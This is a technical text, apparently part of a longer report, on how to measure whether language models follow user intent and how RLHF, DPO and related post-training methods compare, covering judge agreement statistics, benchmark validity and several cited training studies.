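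Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even if one of them is useless. For example, if people pass 90 of 100 answers and fail 10, an LLM judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it misses all 10 failures.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes an answer that people passed | 90 | 85 |
| Fails an answer that people passed | 0 | 5 |
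| Passes an answer that people failed | 10 | 5 |
| Fails an answer that people failed | 0 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Judge 1 passes everything. Its 90% agreement means only that 90% of the answers were good, and a program that always printed "pass" would do as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected from two graders who hand out passes at the same rates but at random, then

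κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

For Judge 1, *P*ₑ is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. Judge 2 passes 90% of the answers, as people do, so its *P*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and its kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

ComplexIF's judges agreed about 95% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 because about 90% of the criteria passed under every judge. Xu and colleagues think the disagreements average out over thousands of criteria, which would explain why the models' ranking hardly changed from judge to judge. A single verdict is much less trustworthy than the ranking. This comparison between judges measures their reliability, so it could miss a mistake that all three make.

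Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are good. A judge that gives the right verdict on 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.90 when half of the answers are good, and 0.76 when 90% are. Evaluators should therefore also report what share of the bad answers a judge correctly identifies. In the table, Judge 1 identifies none of the ten bad answers and Judge 2 identifies five.

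Rank correlation compares the order in which two graders place the models. Spearman's version is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A high rank correlation is good evidence that a judge gets the broad order of models right, but weak evidence that it can tell which of two close models is better or that its scores are accurate. A judge that swaps the best two of five models still gets a Spearman correlation of 0.90, although it would lead a developer to choose the wrong one. A judge that scores every model ten points too low gets a correlation of 1.

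### How human disagreement limits the test of a judge

Evaluators usually test a judge by treating human verdicts as correct. Suppose each human rater is right 90% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect judge will agree with a single rater only 90% of the time, because it will differ whenever the rater is wrong. A judge that agrees with a single rater 88% of the time would be right about 97.5% of the time if its own mistakes were independent too.

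Agreement above 90% would be a bad sign in this example, because the judge could reach it only by sharing some of the raters' mistakes. A judge that favors long answers as much as the raters do may score higher than one that ignores length. Taking the majority verdict of three raters raises the limit to about 97%, but again only if their mistakes are independent. They won't be independent when all three raters lack the same fact about the user.

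InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 75% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and the labelers erred independently, each was right about 85% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match any one of them only about 85% of the time. Some disagreements were presumably differences of taste, with no right answer. When raters agree no more than they would by chance, as with the overall marks in Peng's check of intent fidelity, their verdicts can't show whether a judge is any good.

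### Tests of judges and reward models

An early test shows how much ratings depend on what raters are asked. In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (2023), Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues took 100 documents from ten sources, such as emails, news stories and restaurant reviews. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each document, such as a request to explain the purpose of an agreement mentioned in an email, and three models answered each instruction. Three people judged each of the 900 answers, saying whether it followed the instruction and rating how well it did so from 1 to 5.

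Skopek and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works with more than two raters and with numerical scales. The raters more or less agreed on the yes-or-no question of whether an answer followed the instruction (alpha 0.54), but hardly at all when rating how well it did so (0.11).

They then tested automatic graders against the majority answer to the yes-or-no question. They used AUC, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen response that people accepted above a randomly chosen one they rejected. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

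| Grader | AUC |
|---|---|
| Large PaLM 2 model, average of seven ratings | 81.7% |
| Word overlap with an answer by GPT-4 | 79.5% |
| Large PaLM 2 model, asked to give reasons | 75.0% |
| Three copies of the PaLM 2 model in discussion | 67.1% |
| Number of words in the answer | 42.2% |

The standard errors of the top two results are 1.7 and 1.9 points, so the best language-model judge was not clearly better than counting shared words and phrases. Unlike the counting method, though, it did not need a good answer to compare with. Asking for reasons and holding a discussion both made the judges worse, so a more elaborate procedure is not always better. The models are long out of date, so these results don't show how well today's judges would do.

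*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, though the wrong answer may be more appealing in some other way, such as having a more engaging tone. People agreed on about 94% of the pairs, so there was much less doubt about which verdicts were correct. Even the best LLM judges of 2023 made many mistakes. LLMBar gets this clarity by leaving out cases in which people reasonably disagree about what the user wanted, so it doesn't test judges on them.

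A judge consists of a model and a procedure, and both need testing. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues tested 25 models with 15 procedures on four sets of human verdicts. The results were not always consistent across sets, so a judge that does well on summaries may be a poor choice for emails.

Reward models need similar tests because developers use their scores in training. RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), gives a reward model one correct answer and three incorrect ones for most prompts, and counts how often it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing would do so 25% of the time. One part of the benchmark covers precise instructions, such as a request to avoid a particular letter, and uses programs to decide which answers comply, so human disagreement doesn't affect the results. Reward models scored about 20 points lower overall on RewardBench 2 than on the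 first RewardBench, which offered only two answers per prompt. The part on precise instructions has only 160 prompts, so a score of 50% on it has a margin of error of almost 8 points either way.

The evidence is less encouraging for judges that check the requirements of realistic requests. The judges used for AdvancedIF and Harness-IF agreed only partly with people, and the published figures give little indication of kappa, which depends on how many requirements the answers met. Judges also have biases towards length, position and their own answers, which random resampling won't reveal. An evaluator who adopts one of these judges should have at least two people grade a few hundred answers from the intended use, including many failures.

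### Whether the test covers what users ask for

Validity is harder to check than reliability because nobody can directly measure how well a model follows intent. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence. They call such a quality a construct and use several kinds of evidence to argue that a test measures it, which is known as construct validity. Builders of language-model benchmarks often skip this step. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found recurring problems in how the papers defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models.

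The first kind of evidence concerns a test's content, which should reflect what users want in roughly the right proportions. Many of the constraints in IFEval and IFBench are unusual, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. On ComplexIF, models met only 37.5% of the constraints taken from IFBench, compared with 90.6% of the rubric criteria, which Xu and colleagues describe as closer to what users routinely ask for. The lower figure shows that precise control of form is difficult, but it doesn't show that models ignore most of what users want.

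To check whether a benchmark covers what users want, a developer can have two people read a few hundred recent requests from the product. They list what each user seems to have wanted and mark which items the benchmark could test. If tone and invented facts make up half of the list and the benchmark tests neither, its score covers at most the other half.

The constraints in a test also have to represent the wider ability it claims to measure. Someone who sees a high IFEval score will assume that the model can follow constraints in general, including new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, tested this assumption with new types of constraint. It found that most models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing tests and did not generalize well to the new ones. This is direct evidence against the assumption. Models could also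 overfit to IFBench as developers train on constraints like its own.

### Whether the items group as claimed

If a benchmark measures one skill, models that do well on some of its items should tend to do well on the others, beyond what their general ability would predict. Factor analysis tests this by looking for a small number of unobserved qualities that could explain the correlations between scores.

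In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 1,543 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The analysis treats each benchmark score as the sum of an average level, an effect of one general ability, and a remainder. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the general ability, and the squared loading is the share of variation in the benchmark's scores that the ability explains.

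| Benchmark | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.97 | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.96 | 91% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 0.65 | 43% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.59 | 35% |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 0.57 | 32% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.55 | 30% |

About two thirds of the variation in IFEval scores is therefore separate from general ability. With 541 prompts, random error should account for only about 1% of the variation, so most of the separate part must reflect real differences between models. This counts in IFEval's favour, because a test that measured only general ability would be useless as a measure of intent-following. However, MATH and MuSR scores are just as separate from general ability, and we can't tell from a low loading what the separate part measures.

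After accounting for general ability, IFEval had a slight negative correlation with MuSR (−0.11). Federiakin suggests that developers tune some models for strict compliance and others for open-ended reasoning, or that the two tests reward different styles of answer. The analysis needed to adjust for a negative correlation between IFEval and GPQA when it used raw scores, but not when it used scores corrected for guessing, so small effects like this depend on how evaluators prepare the data.

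Federiakin's leaderboard study used a single IFEval score for each model, so it could not have been a factor analysis of IFEval's 25 types of constraint, although Sha and Zhao describe it as one. It is still unknown whether the 25 types measure one skill or several. To find out, researchers would have to score many models on each type separately, then check whether scores on supposedly related types, such as two kinds of length limit, rise and fall together. They would need more prompts, because IFEval has only a few dozen constraints of each type on average.

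Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, came closer by analysing how over 4,000 language models answered individual questions from the same leaderboard. In their preferred structure, the answer to each question depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. They then randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted their statistical models. The more flexible ones still fitted well, so benchmark names only partly describe which questions belong together. Some questions also remained correlated after the analysis accounted for every factor.

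Hardy and colleagues also found that a tenfold increase in a model's size raised the general factor by 1.05 units and lowered the IFEval factor by 0.08. Instruction tuning with a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, raised the IFEval factor by 1.82. These results could mean that IFEval measures a skill that models learn in fine-tuning, but they could also mean that developers trained on constraints like IFEval's, or that the template simply put the prompt in a form the models recognized. IFBench's results make training on similar constraints a plausible explanation for many models.

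### Agreement with other measures of intent

Two tests of the same construct should rank models similarly. On seven open-weight models, ComplexIF's program-checked tasks and IFBench had a rank correlation of 0.82, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that both measure the same capability. This evidence is weak because the 95% interval with seven models runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.97, and the two tests use the same types of constraint. Comparing ComplexIF's program-checked tasks with its rubric tasks is more useful because the two sets have different requirements and graders. Their rankings of 14 models had a correlation of 0.92.

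Strong models tend to do well on everything, though, so two tests can agree without measuring intent at all. Partial correlation removes what both share with a third measure. If two intent scores have correlation *r* with each other, and correlations *u* and *v* with a general ability index, their partial correlation is

(*r* − *uv*)/√((1 − *u*²)(1 − *v*²)).

Suppose two intent scores correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.80 with general ability. Their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17, so almost all of their agreement would come from general ability. Xu and colleagues did not control for general ability, so it is unclear how much of their 0.92 correlation reflects instruction following.

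Adding models to such a comparison helps less than one might hope. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting fifty versions of one Llama model as fifty independent cases can make a correlation look much more certain than it is.

### Which tests published scores have passed

Developers most need a higher score to predict that users will get what they want more often. Scores based on preferences have come closest to doing this. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's reward model both rank models in nearly the same order as Arena visitors' votes. But a vote is a quick opinion on two answers and doesn't show whether the voter sent the message, ran the code or came back to complain.

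| Score | Reliability | Separate from general ability | Predicts users' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Programs give repeatable verdicts | Largely, but may reflect training on similar constraints | Apparently untested |
| IFBench | Programs give repeatable verdicts | Apparently untested | Apparently untested |
| AdvancedIF | Judge agrees only partly with experts | Apparently untested | Apparently untested |
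| ComplexIF rubric tasks | Ranking stable across judges, scores not | Apparently untested | Apparently untested |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Depends on one judge | Apparently untested | Predicts votes |

OpenAI's simulated deployments predicted how often models would misbehave in use, which shows that predictive tests are feasible, but those failures were mostly about safety. A company with its own users can run a similar test for intent. It scores two versions of its model, gives each to a random half of its users, and counts how often they repeat a request, correct the answer or use it unchanged. One comparison is weak evidence, so the company has to repeat the test over several releases. If the higher-scoring version did better with users in eight of ten tests, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 5% of the time, compared with about 1% for nine of ten.

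## Comparing RLHF with its alternatives

Measuring how well models follow intent also lets developers compare training methods. RLHF takes more computation than DPO because it needs a reward model and a steady supply of new answers generated during training, while DPO can use a fixed set of answer pairs. Published studies have reached different conclusions about which method produces better models, in large part because they used different starting models, training answers and grading methods.

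### What each method optimizes

Let *x* be a prompt and *y* an answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(*y*|*x*), and the starting model, usually called the reference model, gives it with probability π_ref(*y*|*x*). The reward model's score for the answer is *r*(*x*, *y*). RLHF looks for the model that maximizes the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)),

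where the average runs over the training prompts and the answers that the model itself writes to them. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The number *β* sets the price of drifting.

The model that maximizes this average gives each answer the probability

π_ref(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*),

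where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. In the ideal model, the better answer is e^(1/*β*) times as likely as the other, which is 7.4 times for *β* = 0.5 and about 22,000 times for *β* = 0.1.

DPO follows from this formula in four steps.

1. Solve the formula for the reward. This gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + *β* log *Z*(*x*).
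2. Assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with e^*r* as an answer's strength. People then prefer answer *y*_w to answer *y*_l with probability σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).
3. Substitute the expression for the reward. Both answers have the same prompt, so the terms with *Z*(*x*) cancel.
4. Train the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

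For each pair, this means minimizing the DPO loss:

−log σ( *β* log(π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)) − *β* log(π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)) ).

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If *β* is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. DPO therefore rewards making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, even when both become less likely.

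RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution in theory, but RLHF scores answers that the current model has just written, while DPO in its original form learns from answers saved beforehand. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theory guarantees how much a lower DPO loss will raise the expected reward.

Several algorithms can maximize the RLHF objective. PPO uses an extra network to predict the reward and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. It also limits how much one update can change the model (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*). GRPO, a newer relative, replaces the extra network's prediction with the average reward of the model's own answers to the same prompt, according to *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026). If four answers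 to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below it.

Other alternatives change the feedback, the loss or the moment at which the reward model comes in.

- KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It makes good answers more probable than they were under the reference model and bad ones less probable.
- ORPO combines SFT on the preferred answer with a term that raises the odds of that answer relative to the rejected one. It has no reference model.
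- Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N answers to each prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest.
- RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a program.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of methods should differ only in the method. Each of the following conditions protects against a particular unfair advantage.

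| Condition | Who gains if it is broken |
|---|---|
| Same starting checkpoint | The method that starts from the better model |
| Same data | The method with better answers or more judgements to learn from |
| Same tuning budget | The method whose settings got more attention, often the researchers' own |
| Comparable drift | The method that may drift further, if the test misses the side effects |
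| Checkpoints chosen without the test set | The method with more checkpoints, or more erratic ones |
| Judge unrelated to the reward model or training data | PPO, GRPO and best-of-N if the judge resembles the reward model, and SFT if the judge resembles the writer of the examples |
| Answer length reported | The method that lengthens answers most, if the judge likes length |

SFT needs example answers, DPO needs preference pairs and PPO needs a reward model, so the methods can't all use identical data. A reasonable substitute is to give them the same prompts and source of judgement, for example by having one reward model pick the pairs for DPO and score the answers for PPO. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a design that varies the loss separately from the source of the answers, so researchers can tell which made a difference.

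Setting the same *β* for every method doesn't ensure comparable drift, which also depends on the scale of the rewards, the learning rate and the number of updates. Researchers should measure the KL divergence of each trained model on the same prompts. For best-of-N they can calculate it. Rank all the answers that the model might write from worst (0) to best (1). An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of N falls at position *u* with density *N**u*^(*N*−1). The average logarithm of that density is

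log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*,

or 1.8 for *N* = 16. Best-of-16 can therefore lose to a trained model simply because it stays closer to the starting point.

Choosing checkpoints on the test set can produce a large false advantage. Suppose a training run saves 20 equally good checkpoints, and the test measures each with an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. With only two checkpoints, the average overestimate is 1.1 points. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) avoids this by picking DPO and PPO checkpoints by their win rate on separate prompts and using AlpacaEval only for the final test.

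Results also vary with the random seed used in training, so each method needs several runs with different seeds. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did this but then found that the software had not used the seeds when ordering the training data, so nearly all the supposedly separate runs had given identical results. DPO had scored exactly 51.2% on school maths problems with three different seeds, and it averaged 49.1% after Li fixed the error. A confidence interval calculated only from the test prompts would not include this variation between training runs.

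### PPO and DPO before 2025

The early comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models they used. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with PPO-based RLHF. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of prompt better but gave less varied answers.

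After DPO appeared in 2023, researchers wanted to know whether it could replace PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which Lanchantin and colleagues cite as evidence that DPO on saved answers falls short of online methods like PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss function. Comparing two finished models can't separate these effects, because the model trained with the better loss function may also have had better data. Li points out that both studies covered only two or three methods.

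### Four methods on five dimensions

Janiak and colleagues compared more methods. They started with LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, and fine-tuned it on example answers. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, using preferences about both ordinary and harmful requests. They also tried best-of-16 sampling with the reward model used for PPO.

Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. For ordinary requests, the judge assessed conciseness and factuality, meaning how accurate and complete an answer was relative to the instruction. For harmful requests, proactivity meant offering a safe alternative along with a refusal. The safety score combined harmlessness with how often a model wrongly complied or wrongly refused. The table gives the percentages for prompts from datasets not used in training, at a temperature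 of 1.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 60.2 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 91.7 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 80.3 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 71.2 |
| Best-of-16 | 62.6 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 68.9 |

No method came first on all five dimensions. ORPO was slightly ahead on the fifth, the diversity of a model's answers to the same prompt. DPO's long answers helped it offer alternatives to harmful requests but made its answers to ordinary requests less concise. A developer who cares most about following intent would look mainly at factuality, where DPO is stronger, and conciseness, where PPO is stronger.

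However, PPO's figures are doubtful because two of the study's tables are inconsistent. For the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1, PPO's pass rate for conciseness works out to 58.4% from one table and 17.1% from the other. Its pass rate for factuality works out to 58.9% and 65.7%, respectively. The other methods' figures for these two qualities match between the tables. If the second table's PPO figures are right, PPO was the least concise method and among the most factual, which is the reverse of the published conclusion.

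The safety comparison with SFT is also unfair, because the SFT model was trained only on ordinary instructions, while the other models were also trained on safety preferences. Its low safety score may reflect the missing data. Drift is another problem, because Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO to keep its KL divergence below 6 but don't report a similar limit for DPO, KTO or ORPO. They set the limit because further drift led to many more unnecessary refusals.

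To check the judge, three people each assessed four models' answers to 160 prompts, producing 1,920 labels for 640 answers. The four models included the judge itself, Llama 3.1 70B, but none of the trained models in the comparison. The judge agreed with people on 98.4% of the labels about wrongly complying with harmful requests, 84.8% for proactivity, 77.6% for factuality and 63.2% for conciseness. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. When GPT-4o graded some of the same answers, it agreed with Llama 3.1 70B about conciseness only about half the time, so small differences in conciseness mean little.

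Some of the rankings changed with the base model, so a comparison on one base model can give the wrong advice for another. Among the models based on LLaMA-7B, the one trained with DPO complied with 11.0% of one set of harmful requests and the one trained with KTO complied with 28.6%. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2, the DPO model complied with 42.4% and the KTO model with 16.9%.

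### How much the starting point matters

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) tried three training methods from each of two starting points. The first was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned as an assistant. The second was the same model after SFT on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children.

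- DPO treated GPT-5.1's answers as preferred and the Qwen model's own answers as rejected.
- Direct-reward reinforcement learning used helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model as the reward.
- PARED, their own method, trained a small classifier to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from the model's by eight features, such as helpfulness, length and topic. It then rewarded the model for answers that the classifier took for GPT-5.1's.

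Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the results with the original Qwen model's answers on 400 prompts for each audience. It compared each pair in both orders, and disagreements between the orders counted as ties. The table shows win rates with ties excluded.

| Further training | From the instruct checkpoint | From the SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 (by definition) | 79.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 |
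| Direct reward | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

SFT raised the win rate to 79.0%, and DPO then raised it to 82.0%. Starting from the instruct checkpoint instead, DPO lowered the win rate by about 3 points. The 95% intervals are too wide to establish either change. DPO's final win rate was 35 points higher from the SFT checkpoint than from the instruct checkpoint, but most of that gap seems to come from SFT. Reporting only the 82.0% would credit DPO with SFT's gain.

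The starting checkpoint also affected how the methods ranked. Direct reward was far ahead of DPO from the instruct checkpoint but 8 points behind it from the SFT checkpoint. When Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, direct reward scored highest from both checkpoints, with 68.4% and 75.9%, compared with 51.7% and 61.8% for PARED and 47.1% and 54.2% for DPO. SFT alone had been very effective for Qwen, but it left Gemma level with its original version at 50.1%.

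Unequal training may explain part of DPO's poor result. DPO ran for 250 updates with *β* = 0.5, while the two reinforcement learning methods ran for 1,250 updates with *β* = 0.01 and a higher learning rate. When training started from the instruct checkpoint, 344 of DPO's 800 comparisons were ties, which suggests that its answers were often hard to tell from the original model's. Any method would look weak with gentler settings, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO can't improve an instruct model.

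These figures also depend on how ties are counted. Starting from the instruct checkpoint, direct reward had 404 wins, 154 losses and 242 ties, while PARED had 439 wins, 170 losses and 191 ties. If ties are excluded, direct reward is slightly ahead, with a win rate of 72.4% (404/558) against PARED's 72.1%. If each tie counts as half a win, PARED is slightly ahead, with 66.8% against direct reward's 65.6% ((404 + 121)/800).

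Wiliński and colleagues tried to keep the judge separate from training by using a different model for each role. GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, Gemma 3 27B scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. But Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may share some preferences, which would favour direct reward and PARED over DPO. The researchers also acknowledge that the judge may have rewarded style or length.

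A study of racial bias suggests that a model's training before DPO can affect how much DPO changes it. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi et al., 2025) measured bias in Llama 3 by the traits and jobs it associated with speakers of two dialects. DPO generally changed these associations less when SFT came first.

### Saved answers or fresh ones

Offline training uses answers collected in advance, while online training uses answers from the current model, so the feedback addresses that model's own mistakes. Researchers often compare offline DPO with online PPO or GRPO, but these methods differ in both the loss and the source of the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by also running DPO online.

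Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same 1,000 WildChat prompts and the same reward model. For DPO, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Offline DPO took all its answers from the starting model. Semi-online DPO switched to a newer version of the model every few updates, and online DPO did so after every update.

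| Training | New version writes answers | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use a language model to compare answers. In this study, GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on one test and 12 on the other, although both used the same loss, so most of the advantage must come from the new answers generated during training. Online DPO and GRPO ranked in a different order on the two tests, so the study gives little reason to prefer either loss.

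The results for mathematics were similar. With a program checking the answers, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. Semi-online DPO reached 58.9% even though the model generating the answers was replaced with the latest version only every 100 updates. Replacing it less often lets a developer generate many answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

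The large gains on AlpacaEval call for some caution. Online methods optimize more effectively for the reward model's preferences, so they also benefit more if the judge shares them. Answers grew longer during online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias toward length. To correct for this, they chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward on separate prompts and reported the length-controlled win rate. Even so, with GPT-4o as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model trained online scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.5% of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Its accuracy on the competition problems had dropped from 47.4% to 35.0%, so the higher win rate did not reflect a general improvement.

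Developers can use a reward model and a program in the same training run. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for ordinary requests and a program for mathematics, and their model scored 57.3% on the competition problems, 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.1% on Arena-Hard. That is close to the best specialised model in mathematics and better than training on ordinary requests alone. The combined run also had far more prompts, which may explain some of the improvement. Both kinds of reward are useful for following intent, since RLVR on constraints alone can raise constraint scores while making answers worse.

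### Rankings that change with the size of the model

Li tested methods on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The training and the main test used school maths problems, so the results don't directly measure how well models follow intent, but they show how unstable a ranking of methods can be. SimPO, in the table, is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for answer length.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
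|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the four methods reversed completely. Li attributes this to the models' size, partly because the larger ones were better able to learn the required answer format. The test's strict score counts an answer only if it has that format, while its flexible score accepts the right number in other forms. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score was about 85.8% and SFT's was about 76.4%, but their flexible scores were about 80.9% and 80.3%, so nearly all of SimPO's 9-point lead disappears when the format doesn't matter.

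A developer interested in instruction following can reasonably measure the format, but it should have its own score. The 7-billion-parameter results are from before Li corrected the seeds, so they amount to one training run per method. SFT used the dataset's correct solutions, while the preference methods used the model's own attempts, which may have given SFT an advantage in the smaller models.

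Li then compared 20 versions of preference training, including DPO, at 1.5 billion parameters. With five runs each and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, yet the difference was still not significant after the correction because DPO's scores varied by more than 2 points from run to run. The results support DPO as a sensible default but don't show that all its variants are equivalent.

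Online training had a clear advantage at this size. A version of GRPO scored 58.0%, and DPO scored 49.1%. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher, at 34.0% to GRPO's 32.5%. Li suggests that a model has to produce enough correct answers of its own before it can learn from them.

### Rubrics as a source of reward

Rubric-based training replaces the reward model's score with a judge's verdicts on a list of criteria. It can use the same algorithms as RLHF, so comparing rubrics with PPO or DPO amounts to comparing types of feedback.

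He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick this way. A model they had fine-tuned on experts' rubrics wrote criteria for each training prompt, and their fine-tuned judge checked the answers. They tried an all-or-nothing reward and a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met. The table shows the percentage of AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion.

| Training | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average |
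|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional reward | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward gave the best average, perhaps because it matches the benchmark's own scoring rule. He et al. also suggest that partial credit passes on more of the judge's mistakes. The fractional reward did much better on conversations but left the model worse at single requests than before training. A mixture of the two rewards had a reported average of 55.7, but its three published scores average 52.8, so its rank is unclear.

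The gain of 6.7 points from the all-or-nothing reward is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts. Some of it may come from similarity between the training and test prompts, since experts at the same company wrote both. On MultiChallenge, a separate test of conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, but each score has a margin of error of almost 6 points because the test has only 273 prompts. The IFEval score hardly changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%, but the model had little room to improve.

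He et al. compared their method only with the model they started from, so their experiment doesn't show whether rubrics work better than a reward model or DPO. A fair test would train three copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts, one with rewards from a rubric judge, one with rewards from a reward model, and one with DPO on pairs ranked by the rubric judge. People who had no part in the training could then grade the answers.

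### Which findings hold across studies

The advantage of fresh answers has the most support. It appears with different models, for both open-ended requests and mathematics. It also appears with online DPO, so it doesn't depend on switching to PPO or GRPO. But it does depend on the reward used to score the answers. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, online training on helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered the SFT model's win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%.

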